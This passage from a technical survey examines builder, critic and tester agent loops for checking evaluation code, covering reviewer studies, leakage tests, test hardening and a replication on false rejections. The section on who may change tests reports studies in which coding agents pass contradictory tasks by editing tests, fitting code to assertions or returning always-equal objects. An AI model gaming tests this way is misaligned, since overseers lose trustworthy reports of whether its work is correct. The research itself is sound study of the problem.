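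The experiment provides little evidence about how much withholding facts harms a review, because a reviewer could recognise many of the planted errors from the work alone. The most relevant errors are those that would cause trouble in the intended environment. The single same-session review caught 18% of these and the fresh session caught 13%, as one would expect if the conversation contained useful facts. But the reviewer that knew the original request caught only 9%, and Song did not test these differences for significance.

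### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Anthropic has described a system in which a builder and a critic produce complete web applications. It differs from AlphaLab's in two useful ways: the agents agree in advance on what the finished work must do, and the critic uses the running program as well as reading about it.

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), an engineer at Anthropic explains how the first version worked:

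1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a description of the product.
2. A generator, which is the builder, proposes the next feature and the checks that would show it works.
3. An evaluator, which is the critic, reviews this proposal. They exchange files until they agree.
4. The generator writes the code.
5. The evaluator opens the application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks its database and its responses to requests.
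6. The evaluator grades the result on several criteria. If any grade is below its threshold, the generator gets a list of faults and tries again.

Agreeing on the criteria first makes it harder for the generator to define success as whatever it wrote. It also gives the evaluator some of the information it lacks when it starts with a fresh context. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about the same system, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) add that both agents regularly receive the original product description. The evaluator therefore knows what the program is for without reading the generator's reasoning.

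The criteria were detailed, with 27 for the level editor in a program for making retro video games. For evaluation code, the agents might similarly agree that no training answer may extend past the start of the test period, or that forecasts copied from the answers must get a perfect score. However, if both agents misunderstand the task, they can agree on the wrong criteria.

The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by having each build the game-making program. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the characters did not respond to the keyboard, so nobody could play the games. The full system's version worked, with some minor flaws, but cost more than 20 times as much. Prabaker and Wilson put the full system's run at about six hours and $200.

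Using the program revealed faults that other checks had missed. For example, Prabaker and Wilson mention that the server's web addresses were in the wrong order. The unit tests (automated tests of small parts of a program) had not caught this error, which could have broken the application in use.

Evaluation code is harder to check this way because a forecasting program with data leakage runs normally and reports a good score, whereas a game that doesn't respond to the arrow keys is obviously broken. Similarly, when the system built a music program, the evaluator could operate every control but couldn't hear the result, and the music was poor.

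### Critics that approve too easily

The separate evaluator was too lenient in early runs. The engineer saw it find real faults, dismiss them as unimportant and approve the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed less obvious bugs.

More thorough testing helps with faults that the critic has not found, but faults that it has found and excused require stricter rules for approval. AlphaLab also lets its critic decide which findings are blocking. Letting the embargo finding pass was reasonable, but a critic could excuse a serious leak in the same way. A developer could prevent this by making every unresolved report of leakage blocking, though this would mean more work on false alarms.

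The engineer improved the evaluator by reading its logs, finding cases where its judgment differed from the engineer's, and changing its prompt. After several rounds, its grades seemed reasonable and its reports were specific enough for the generator to act on. It still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in features that a user would reach only after several steps.

Using a separate evaluator did not by itself remove the leniency, but the engineer found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. This supports giving the critic its own prompt as well as its own session.

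The evaluator also became less useful as the generator improved. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.5 was working near the limit of its ability, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into separately graded features and had the evaluator check the application only after a long stretch of building. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In the music program, which took about four hours and $124, it found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything.

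That rule is harder to apply to evaluation code, because a leak causes no visible failure from which the developer could judge whether the builder is reliable. Dropping the critic also saves less, since AlphaLab's loop costs a few dollars at most.

This evidence comes from an engineer's account of building applications, not a controlled measurement of error detection. The comparison on the game-making program added a planner, an evaluator and a much larger budget at once, so it doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. Neither account reports what share of the faults the evaluator found or how often it flagged correct work as faulty.

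### Critics from another model

If two copies of a model share a misunderstanding, a fresh session won't remove it. Using a model from a different company as the critic might work better, and several experiments from 2026 tested this.

In the most informative study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) started with programs that ten models had written for requests based on real open-source projects. They took 109 wrong programs from each model and paired each with a correct program the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Each review had a fresh environment with no information about who had written the code, and the reviewer could write and run its own tests.

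The table shows five of the ten reviewers. The last column adds the two error rates. Lower is better, and a reviewer that accepted a fixed share of programs at random would get 100%.

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 96% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 96% |
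| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 99% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong programs much more often than Opus 5.5 did, but it rejected correct programs almost as often as wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one wrong program, it rejected only the wrong one 8.6% of the time and, by subtraction, only the correct one about 7.4% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figures are 18.8% and about 3.6%. When Opus 5.5 gave the two programs different verdicts, it was therefore right about five times out of six, but it usually accepted both.

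The errors were probably harder to find than average. Each wrong program had been submitted as finished, so its author's own checks had already missed the problem. A critic in a builder, critic and tester loop faces a similar selection of errors, at least if the builder checks its work before handing it over.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared how each model reviewed its own programs and those of the other nine. The three GPT reviewers were stricter with the other models' programs, whether right or wrong. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs but only 37% to 52% of the others', and they rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct programs but 45% to 61% of the others'. This weakens the case for using a different model as the reviewer, because the extra errors caught came with nearly as large an increase in false alarms.

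The case for having a different model review the code is stronger with Opus 5.5, which caught only 9% of its own wrong programs but 25% of the other models'. It rejected 8% of correct programs overall, so it can have rejected at most about 9% of the other models' correct programs. The gain in errors caught is therefore larger than any possible increase in false alarms.

These comparisons show that a model can still judge its own code differently from other code, even in a fresh context and without being told who wrote it. It may recognise something in the style, or it may misread the request the same way when writing and when reviewing, so that the wrong program looks right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't isolate the effect of using a different model family, because the nine other models that wrote code included some from the reviewer's own company.

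### Adding a second critic

A different model may be more useful as a second critic than as a replacement for the first. In the follow-up study, Song gave the same 30 pieces of work to models from OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1, at 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, scored 24.0%. On the Python programs, Claude in a fresh session scored higher than GPT-5.4, at 40.7% compared with 37.2%.

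However, GPT-5.4 and Claude often found different errors. In the first run, one fresh review by each together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%). But on the 29 pieces where all the reviews had worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, so part of the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer. These figures also leave out the false alarms that a second critic adds. Some of GPT-5.4's and Gemini's false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, such as a report that an unfamiliar tool did not exist.

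The value of a second opinion depends on how often the two critics make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses this as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In a text-classification task, *r* was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, measured a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. At those values, two critics are equivalent to about 1.3 independent critics if they come from the same family and 1.5 if they don't. Errors in code review may be more or less correlated than errors in labelling, but the calculation suggests that using critics from different families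 helps modestly and still falls well short of having two independent critics.

### Which model should review which

The choice of reviewer can also make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review them in every pairing of writer and reviewer. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a complete corrected version.

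| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it repaired 26 that had failed and broke five that had worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it repaired three and broke 13, so using two different models does not alone explain the benefit. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, compared with 18.1 from Claude's review, and the difference may reflect Claude's greater skill at these problems. Claude also did slightly better writing the solutions alone than reviewing GPT-5.5's.

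GPT-5.5 did so much damage partly because its version replaced the draft automatically. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. AlphaLab avoids this by leaving all changes to the builder.

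## Tests written by agents: what execution can show

The builder has to decide whether each finding from the critic is true, and running the code can often settle the question. Suppose the critic reports that Friday morning's forecast uses Friday's closing price. The tester can run the program twice, changing only that price between runs. If the forecast changes, the program has lookahead bias, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the two runs.

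*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of evidence to audit verifiers, which are programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. A language model read the verifiers for 82 tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam and reported 723 faults. A second model tried to refute each one, with any doubt counting as a refutation, and 158 survived. The team then tested 70 of these by submitting work that the verifier should score wrongly if the finding was right. The verifier scored the work wrongly in 36 cases and correctly in two. One attempt failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because even the official solution did not get full marks on the team's setup. Execution therefore confirmed nearly every finding it could settle, but almost half of the 70 remained unsettled.

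### When the test repeats the mistake

A test compares what a program does with what someone thinks it should do. If the tester shares the builder's misunderstanding, the test passes and the wrong code looks correct. For example, AlphaLab's traffic code used a seasonal period of 168 where the benchmark uses 24. A tester that took 168 from the code and calculated the MASE by hand would have got the same wrong value as the program.

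*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a real case in Java. A function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same letters, even when they were stored as different types of object. The faulty version returned "not equal" for such a pair, and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring that result.

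They measured the effect on 318 faulty functions, using 11 language models. Most tests neither required the faulty behaviour nor exposed it, and the table gives the average share that did each.

| What the model saw | Required the fault | Exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and a description of its purpose | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
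| Neither, only the surrounding code | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

A model wrote each description from the faulty code, with instructions to state what the function was meant to do. Adding the description made little difference while the code was still visible. Removing the code helped much more, raising the number of functions with at least one fault-exposing test from 45 to 73. The last row shows how much the faulty code limited the models, though it is not a practical option because nobody has the corrected code yet.

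Starting a fresh session does not solve this problem if the tester still reads the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty Python programs. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session with only the task description detected 25%. The tests ran at least 95% of the lines in both cases, so line coverage does not explain the gap. Adding the code to the description in a fresh session lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points.

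These were small programming problems, and the researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect. Still, AlphaLab's tester could easily follow the same principle. It could write the expected results from the task description and the metric's published definition before opening the evaluation code to see which functions to call. This would not help if the task description were wrong.

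A test can also fail when the work is correct. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system that writes verifiers. On a set of command-line tasks, its verifiers rejected an untouched starting state 97% of the time but accepted only 45% of the official solutions. A builder that trusted every failure would often have tried to fix work that was already correct.

The next four tests reduce this risk because their expected results follow from arithmetic or the rules of the experiment, so the tester has less to guess.

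### A score worked out by hand

The tester gives the scoring function a few invented forecasts and compares the result with a value computed by hand. If two forecasts miss by 1 and 7, the mean absolute error is 4 and the RMSE is √((1 + 49) ÷ 2) = 5. The misses need to differ in size, because two misses of 4 give the same value for both measures, and the test would pass even if the code computed the wrong one.

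Zhang and colleagues found a fault that a test could expose in the verifier for a genetics task. The verifier was supposed to compute the precision of a list of genes, but it left the incorrect genes out of the calculation. If a program reports two correct genes and two incorrect ones, its precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, but the verifier would compute 2 ÷ 2 = 100%. A test containing only correct genes would not reveal the fault.

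The example should also have the same format as the real data. In the log-loss case described earlier, the code stored the answers as words but passed numbers to the scoring function. A forecast that puts a probability of 0.5 on the actual outcome should score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the faulty code would have returned 0. But if the tester had written its invented answers as numbers, the function would probably have worked and the test would have passed.

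This check finds wrong formulas, units and averages. It cannot find data leakage, because a correct formula also gives a high score to a model that has seen the answers.

### Changing the future

The tester checks for lookahead bias by running the whole program on the real data and again on a copy with every value after a chosen moment changed. Forecasts made up to that moment must be the same in both runs.

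Suppose a shop sells 10, 12, 11 and 13 items on four days, and a program should forecast the fourth day's sales as the average of the first three, which is 11. If the program wrongly averages all four days, it forecasts 11.5. Changing the last value to 53 raises that forecast to 21.5, which exposes the error because a correct program would still forecast 11.

The same test can expose a missing embargo. In the earlier example of five-day returns, the answer in the training row for day 100 depends on the price on day 105. If the tester changes all prices after day 101, that answer changes, which changes the trained model and usually its forecast for day 101.

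Some details decide whether the test works:

- The change must start at the moment of the forecast. AlphaLab's volatility input included the current day's close, so changing prices only from the next day would have missed the leak.
- Both runs need the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Otherwise, training can give different forecasts without any leak.
- The tester should compare the model's inputs as well as its forecasts, since a model may happen to ignore a leaked input.
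- The test covers only the settings it uses. The fault in AlphaLab's traffic code appeared only when the context window was longer than the available history.

The test will also fail to detect wrong dates in the data. If a table lists an economic figure under the month it describes instead of its release date, the test treats the figure as already known and leaves it unchanged.

### Shuffling the labels

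Labels are the correct answers that a model learns to predict. If the tester assigns labels to rows at random, the inputs no longer contain information about them, so a trained model should do no better than chance. A better score points to a fault in the evaluation code.

Chance accuracy depends on the data. It is 50% when the correct answers are split equally between yes and no, but if 90% of them are no, a model that always answers no is right 90% of the time.

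The tester should shuffle the labels in the original data before the program splits the rows or builds any inputs. MLE-STAR's script for Spaceship Titanic built inputs from the answer column. If the tester shuffled that column at the start, the inputs would contain the shuffled answers and the model would still predict them well, which would reveal the leak. Shuffling only the training labels after the script had built the inputs would lower the score to chance and hide the leak.

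The shuffled-label test can also detect duplicates created by the program. If a faulty join makes 10% of the test rows copies of training rows, a model that remembers them scores 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% on shuffled labels. With 1,000 test rows, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so 55% is suspicious. With 1% duplicates, the expected score is 50.5%, which is too close to chance to stand out. The test also usually misses duplicates that were already in the original file, because the two copies receive their shuffled labels separately.

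Shuffling the labels would also expose a program that uses them to choose its columns before splitting the data, as in Yang and colleagues' example.

Time series need more care because answers that cover several days overlap. Shuffling the finished answers would remove this overlap, and with it the kind of leak that Li found on pure noise. Shuffling the daily returns and having the program rebuild both inputs and answers from them is better.

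Shuffling cannot detect a leak that is already in the data. If a model predicts yearly salary from monthly salary, shuffling the yearly salaries breaks the link between the two, so the score falls to chance, just as it would with inputs that don't leak the answer.

### Submitting nothing

A system that does no work should earn no credit. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires the verifier for each training task to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a correctly finished one. The second requirement rules out a verifier that rejects everything, which would pass the first. *Anchor* (2026) reports that both requirements hold on all 300 of its business-software tasks.

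Other benchmarks have done worse. *EvoCowork* (2026) ran the check on 240 office tasks, and 22 gave some credit for an empty output folder, though never more than a quarter of the marks. The fault was more serious in τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests. On 24 airline tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, for instance because the agent should refuse a request. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that 23 of these tasks had no other check that counted towards the score, so doing nothing earned full marks.

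Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, tried a slightly more active version in an audit of a large coding benchmark. The agent only repeated each instruction it received. Some verifiers gave it credit, and one gave it full marks because that verifier searched the answer for words that also appeared in the instruction. Jarmak does not say how many verifiers failed, so the audit shows that the fault occurs in practice but not how common it is.

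A simple program can also expose leaked answers. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent diagnoses failed training runs. On an early version, a program that only looked for keywords got a perfect score of 1.000 because information attached to the prompts revealed the answers. After the repair, the program scored 0.296.

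For a forecasting program, the equivalent is an empty file, which should produce an error or the worst possible score. This test can catch code that skips missing forecasts and averages the rest. But passing it is only weak evidence that the code handles nearly correct work properly. On 33 other τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted, on average, almost half of the submissions that left out one required step or got one detail slightly wrong.

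It also misses an answer that is correct for the wrong reason. In *Permission Denied* (2026), an agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens. The download failed, but the agent submitted the exact number, possibly from memory, which the verifier accepted because it checked only for that number in the answer file.

### Errors that need a reader

The table applies the four tests to errors from earlier cases, assuming that the tester sets them up correctly.

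| Error | Score by hand | Changed future | Shuffled labels | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss that is always 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Volatility that includes the current day | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Inputs built from the answer column | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong seasonal period in MASE | Only with the benchmark's definition | No | No | No |
| Monthly salary used to predict yearly salary | No | No | No | No |
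| Economic figure dated before its release | No | No | No | No |

The last two errors pass all four tests because the program handles its data consistently. Catching them requires knowing what the columns mean and when their values became available, so the critic still has to read the code, however good the tests are.

Agents' tests may also leave out the parts of the program that matter. A mock replaces a real component during a test, usually by returning fixed values. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of the test changes made by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those made by others. Mocks make tests faster, but a test that mocks the data-loading code can't detect a leak there.

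### Tests and fixes written together

Programmers often check a repair with a test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. This shows that the repair changed the tested behaviour, but the new behaviour can still be wrong.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When printing a formula, SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators. The formula *c*/(1/*x*) equals *cx*, but without the brackets it becomes *c*/1/*x*, which means *c*/*x*. One test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text. It failed before the correct repair and passed after it, but it also accepted an incorrect repair that rewrote the expression and left the bracket rule broken. A stricter test checked the exact output for two expressions and rejected the incorrect repair.

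To measure how common this is, the study had a language model write plausible but wrong variants of each official repair. It classed a test as lax if at least 20.2% of the variants passed it but failed the official test. That threshold was the median, so half of the tests that met the usual standard counted as lax. An agent then tried to fix the same bugs with and without the tests.

| Test given to the agent | Bugs fixed without it | Bugs fixed with it |
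|---|---|---|
| Strict | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the correct repair | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Lax tests were no help at all, although they met the usual standard, and tests that rejected the correct repair did harm.

When one agent wrote both the test and the repair, the two tended to be wrong on the same bugs. The repair was wrong for 38.3% of the bugs and the test for 27.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong for 0.383 × 0.277 = 10.6% of bugs. Both were actually wrong for 19.9%, 1.87 times as many. The study attributes this to a shared misreading of the bug report, but part of the excess may arise because hard bugs make both errors more likely.

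The study's remedy, CoHarden, repeatedly tightens the test:

1. The agent writes a test from the bug report and may not change the program yet.
2. It writes a repair and adjusts the test, which must fail without the repair and pass with it.
3. A language model writes up to 12 altered versions of the repair, each meant to be wrong in a plausible way.
4. The system runs these versions against the new test and the previous round's test.
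5. If more than 20% of them pass the new test but failed the old one, the new test has become too lax. The agent sees which versions survived and revises both the test and the repair.
6. The loop stops when the test has changed substantially and the share is at most 20%, or after five rounds.

With 12 altered versions, another round follows if the new test accepts three (25%) that the old test rejects, while two (17%) are acceptable. The comparison needs no official answer, but it misses wrong versions that both tests accept.

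The main experiment used GPT-5-mini on 433 bugs from real Python projects.

| Method | Correct repairs | Tests that meet the usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test and repair written together | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| With hardening, but no test written first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| With the test written first, but no hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |

The full method repaired about 35 more bugs than the ordinary one, at a cost of $0.84 per bug instead of $0.56. Neither part helped much alone. Writing the test first without hardening it gave the best tests by the usual standard but the fewest correct repairs, which again shows that tests can meet that standard without leading to correct repairs. Five rounds of ordinary self-correction raised correct repairs to only 63.8%, so the extra attempts do not explain the gain. Most of the gain came in the second round, when correct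 repairs rose from 61.0% to 67.8%, and they levelled off after the third. With Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, the full method raised correct repairs from 70.8% to 78.7%.

A tester can apply the same idea to evaluation code by putting known faults into a copy and checking that the tests fail. For instance, the tester could remove the repaired limit on the context window from AlphaLab's traffic code and rerun its 23 tests. If they all still passed, none of them would detect the loss of that repair.

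### Who may change the tests

All the agents in Hogan and colleagues' AlphaLab have the same command-line tools, and the loop can end when all tests pass. A builder that can edit the tests could therefore end the loop by weakening a test instead of fixing the code.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents break rules to pass tests. It used existing programming tasks with tests changed to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 5 where the instructions implied 4. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had broken the rules. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered answer and 54% of those with two contradictory answers. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed the contradictory tasks mainly by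 editing the tests.

An edited test can look harmless in a summary of results. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes how a small coding agent was trained, lists assertions that check nothing, such as `assert x == x` or a real assertion inside code that suppresses its error. An assertion in a function that nothing calls also checks nothing. Testers can also weaken their tests unintentionally. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that keeping only the tests that pass on the current code can discard tests that expose its faults.

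The obvious remedy is to let the builder read and run the tests but not change them, and to restore the original files before the final run. When Zhong and colleagues did this, it worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

A builder can still cheat when the tests are read-only. It can recognise a test's input and return the expected answer for that case alone, or return an object that compares as equal to anything. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks by fitting its code to the faulty assertion, and left no tests edited. A few extra tests that the builder never sees would help expose code fitted to particular inputs.

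Write protection also creates a problem when the test is wrong and the code is right, because the builder, like the agents in ImpossibleBench, can then pass only by damaging its program. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option to stop and ask for a person when they found an error in the task. On the contradictory tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, although it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. In a builder, critic and tester loop, the builder could report a suspected error to the tester, which would check the test against the task description and correct it if necessary.

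## How often critics reject correct code: a study and its replication

A builder needs an estimate of how often the critic's complaints are wrong. In the experiments described so far, critics raised false alarms on 0% to 94% of correct programs, depending on the model, the prompt and the code. Two studies from 2026 examined this question using the same programs and prompts. The second study found that some of the test code released with the first had never tested anything, and that many programs labelled correct had faults.

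### The original experiment

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave language models a written requirement and a short Python function and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The functions came from three public collections of programming problems: HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs. Each requirement had a correct program and a buggy one, for a total of 737 pairs, so Jin and Chen could count false rejections and missed errors on the same problems.

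Each model reviewed every program with three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, YES or NO. The second asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. The third asked for a verdict and, if it was NO, an explanation and a corrected program.

The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
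|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |
| Average | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

Jin and Chen conclude that fuller prompts lead to more false rejections. The fullest prompt did raise the false-rejection rate for every model on every collection, but adding only a request for an explanation had mixed effects and lowered the rate for Gemini and Mistral.

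The fullest prompt also reduced the share of buggy programs that the models accepted, from 11.5% to 7.9%. The models rejected more programs of both kinds, but the increase in rejections was about five times as large for correct programs as for buggy ones.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. Almost half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement the task did not contain, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as < instead of ≤, and 12% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

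### Verdict first or reasons first

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so an explanation written afterwards can't change it. The request for a fix can still influence the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before answering. Two of the three steps in the fullest prompt apply only after a NO, which may make NO seem like the expected answer.

Whether a model gives its reason before or after its verdict does matter, at least for weaker models. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs written in Verilog. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while 11 of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. For three models that normally gave short answers, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the design step by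 step after the verdict did not help. In 15 reviews, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation.

A critic that writes its findings before its verdict avoids this problem without extra work. The gain is likely to be small for models that already reason at length before answering, since Mahmud found little change in those.

### Checking a complaint by running the fix

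Jin and Chen also proposed a filter that checks rejections. It runs the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix on the collection's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o, then compares the results.

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the program, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program, because the fix would have broken it |
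| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Has the reviewer try again, at most twice, and otherwise keeps the rejection |

Suppose a function should return the largest number in a non-empty list. A reviewer rejects a correct version because it would crash on an empty list, and adds a line that returns 0 in that case. Both versions give the same outputs on every valid list, so the filter accepts the original. Another reviewer rewrites the function to start from 0 and look for anything larger. For the list −3, −1, the original returns −1 and the rewrite returns 0, so the rewrite fails and the filter again accepts the original.

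With the filter, the average false rejection rate under the fullest prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Missed errors rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any collection. Some increase is unavoidable because a buggy program can pass tests that don't cover its fault.

### The replication

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models from six companies, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It reused the original programs, prompts and filter, and added Java versions of the HumanEval problems.

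Farrag scored the newer models exactly as the original study had. With the fullest prompt, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, a third of the original 60.7%. The labels were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Better models are the likely reason, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed, and the replication can't separate the effects of these changes.

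Farrag then corrected the labels in two stages. The first removed programs that did not compile or whose labels disagreed with stronger tests. The second checked disputed programs against their written requirements.

| Study and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explanation and fix | Missed errors, verdict only | Missed errors, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
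| Replication, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Replication, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Replication, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The fullest prompt still raised the false rejection rate, so the direction of the original finding holds. The proportional increase was also similar, with rates roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times those for a verdict alone. But such an increase matters much less when the starting rate is 3.7% rather than 41.9%.

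False-rejection rates varied widely between models. After the stronger tests, the rate with the fullest prompt was 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash and 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also tried Claude Opus 5.5, which rejected 3.8% of correct code, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. A developer would therefore probably gain more by choosing the critic's model well than by dropping the request for a fix.

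### Assertions that never ran

The replication found a fault in the tests released for MBPP. Each test defined a function containing three assertions, which are statements that stop the program if a condition is false. Nothing called that function, so Python never evaluated the assertions.

The following invented code has the same fault:

```python
def double(x):
    return x + 2              # wrong: should be 2 * x

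test_code = """
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3) == 6
"""

exec(test_code)               # defines check, but does not run it
print("passed")
```

The function returns 5 for an input of 3, so the assertion is false. But `exec` only defines `check`, so the program still prints "passed". Adding `check(double)` before the last line would run the assertion and stop the program with an error.

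As a result, any MBPP program that Python could load passed its tests. All 533 programs labelled correct passed, and so did 252 of the 533 labelled buggy. The other 281 failed only because they would not load, most of them due to bad indentation. When Farrag called the assertions, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed and none of those labelled buggy did.

Jin and Chen labelled each program by whether it was the reference solution or the altered version, not by its results on these tests. The fault therefore did not create wrong labels, but it hid the 26 failures that would have shown that some labels were wrong.

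Those 26 failures came from far fewer programs, because the 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different problems. Each correct program appears about six times, so one wrong label counts against a reviewer repeatedly. Eight programs labelled correct were faulty, and they made up 46 of the 533 pairs.

The fault also weakened the filter, because these tests could not show that a fix had broken a program or that the original was buggy. In the replication, the filter overturned eight correct rejections of buggy MBPP programs when it used the released tests, and none when the assertions were called.

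The original study had hundreds of deliberately faulty programs, so counting how many passed the released tests would have exposed the problem.

The replication itself had evaluation errors. In a pilot run, a wrong function name made the code report that no HumanEval program could load. A later check found that reviewers in one part of the experiment had received wrong or incomplete test results for 389 of 1,036 programs, and Farrag had to repeat those reviews.

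### False alarms that were sound

Many rejections that looked like false alarms were correct. Farrag eventually found real defects in 79 of the 424 programs that still counted as correct after the stronger tests, mostly by following up rejections. Some of these programs gave different outputs from a reviewer's fix when the filter compared the two. Others failed on inputs taken from the reviewers' complaints or from the written requirements. In one group of 39 newly confirmed defects, a reviewer had already identified 29.

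One MBPP problem asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the answer is 7, but the program labeled correct returned 6, whose factorial, 720, is not divisible by 7. The program passed even the replication's stronger checks because they did not test this input.

Whether to count all 79 programs as defective is partly a matter of judgment. In 29 of them, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, for example when a result is too large for Java's ordinary integers. If those 29 count as correct, the false rejection rate is 5.0% when the critic gives only a verdict and 8.7% when it also gives an explanation and a fix.

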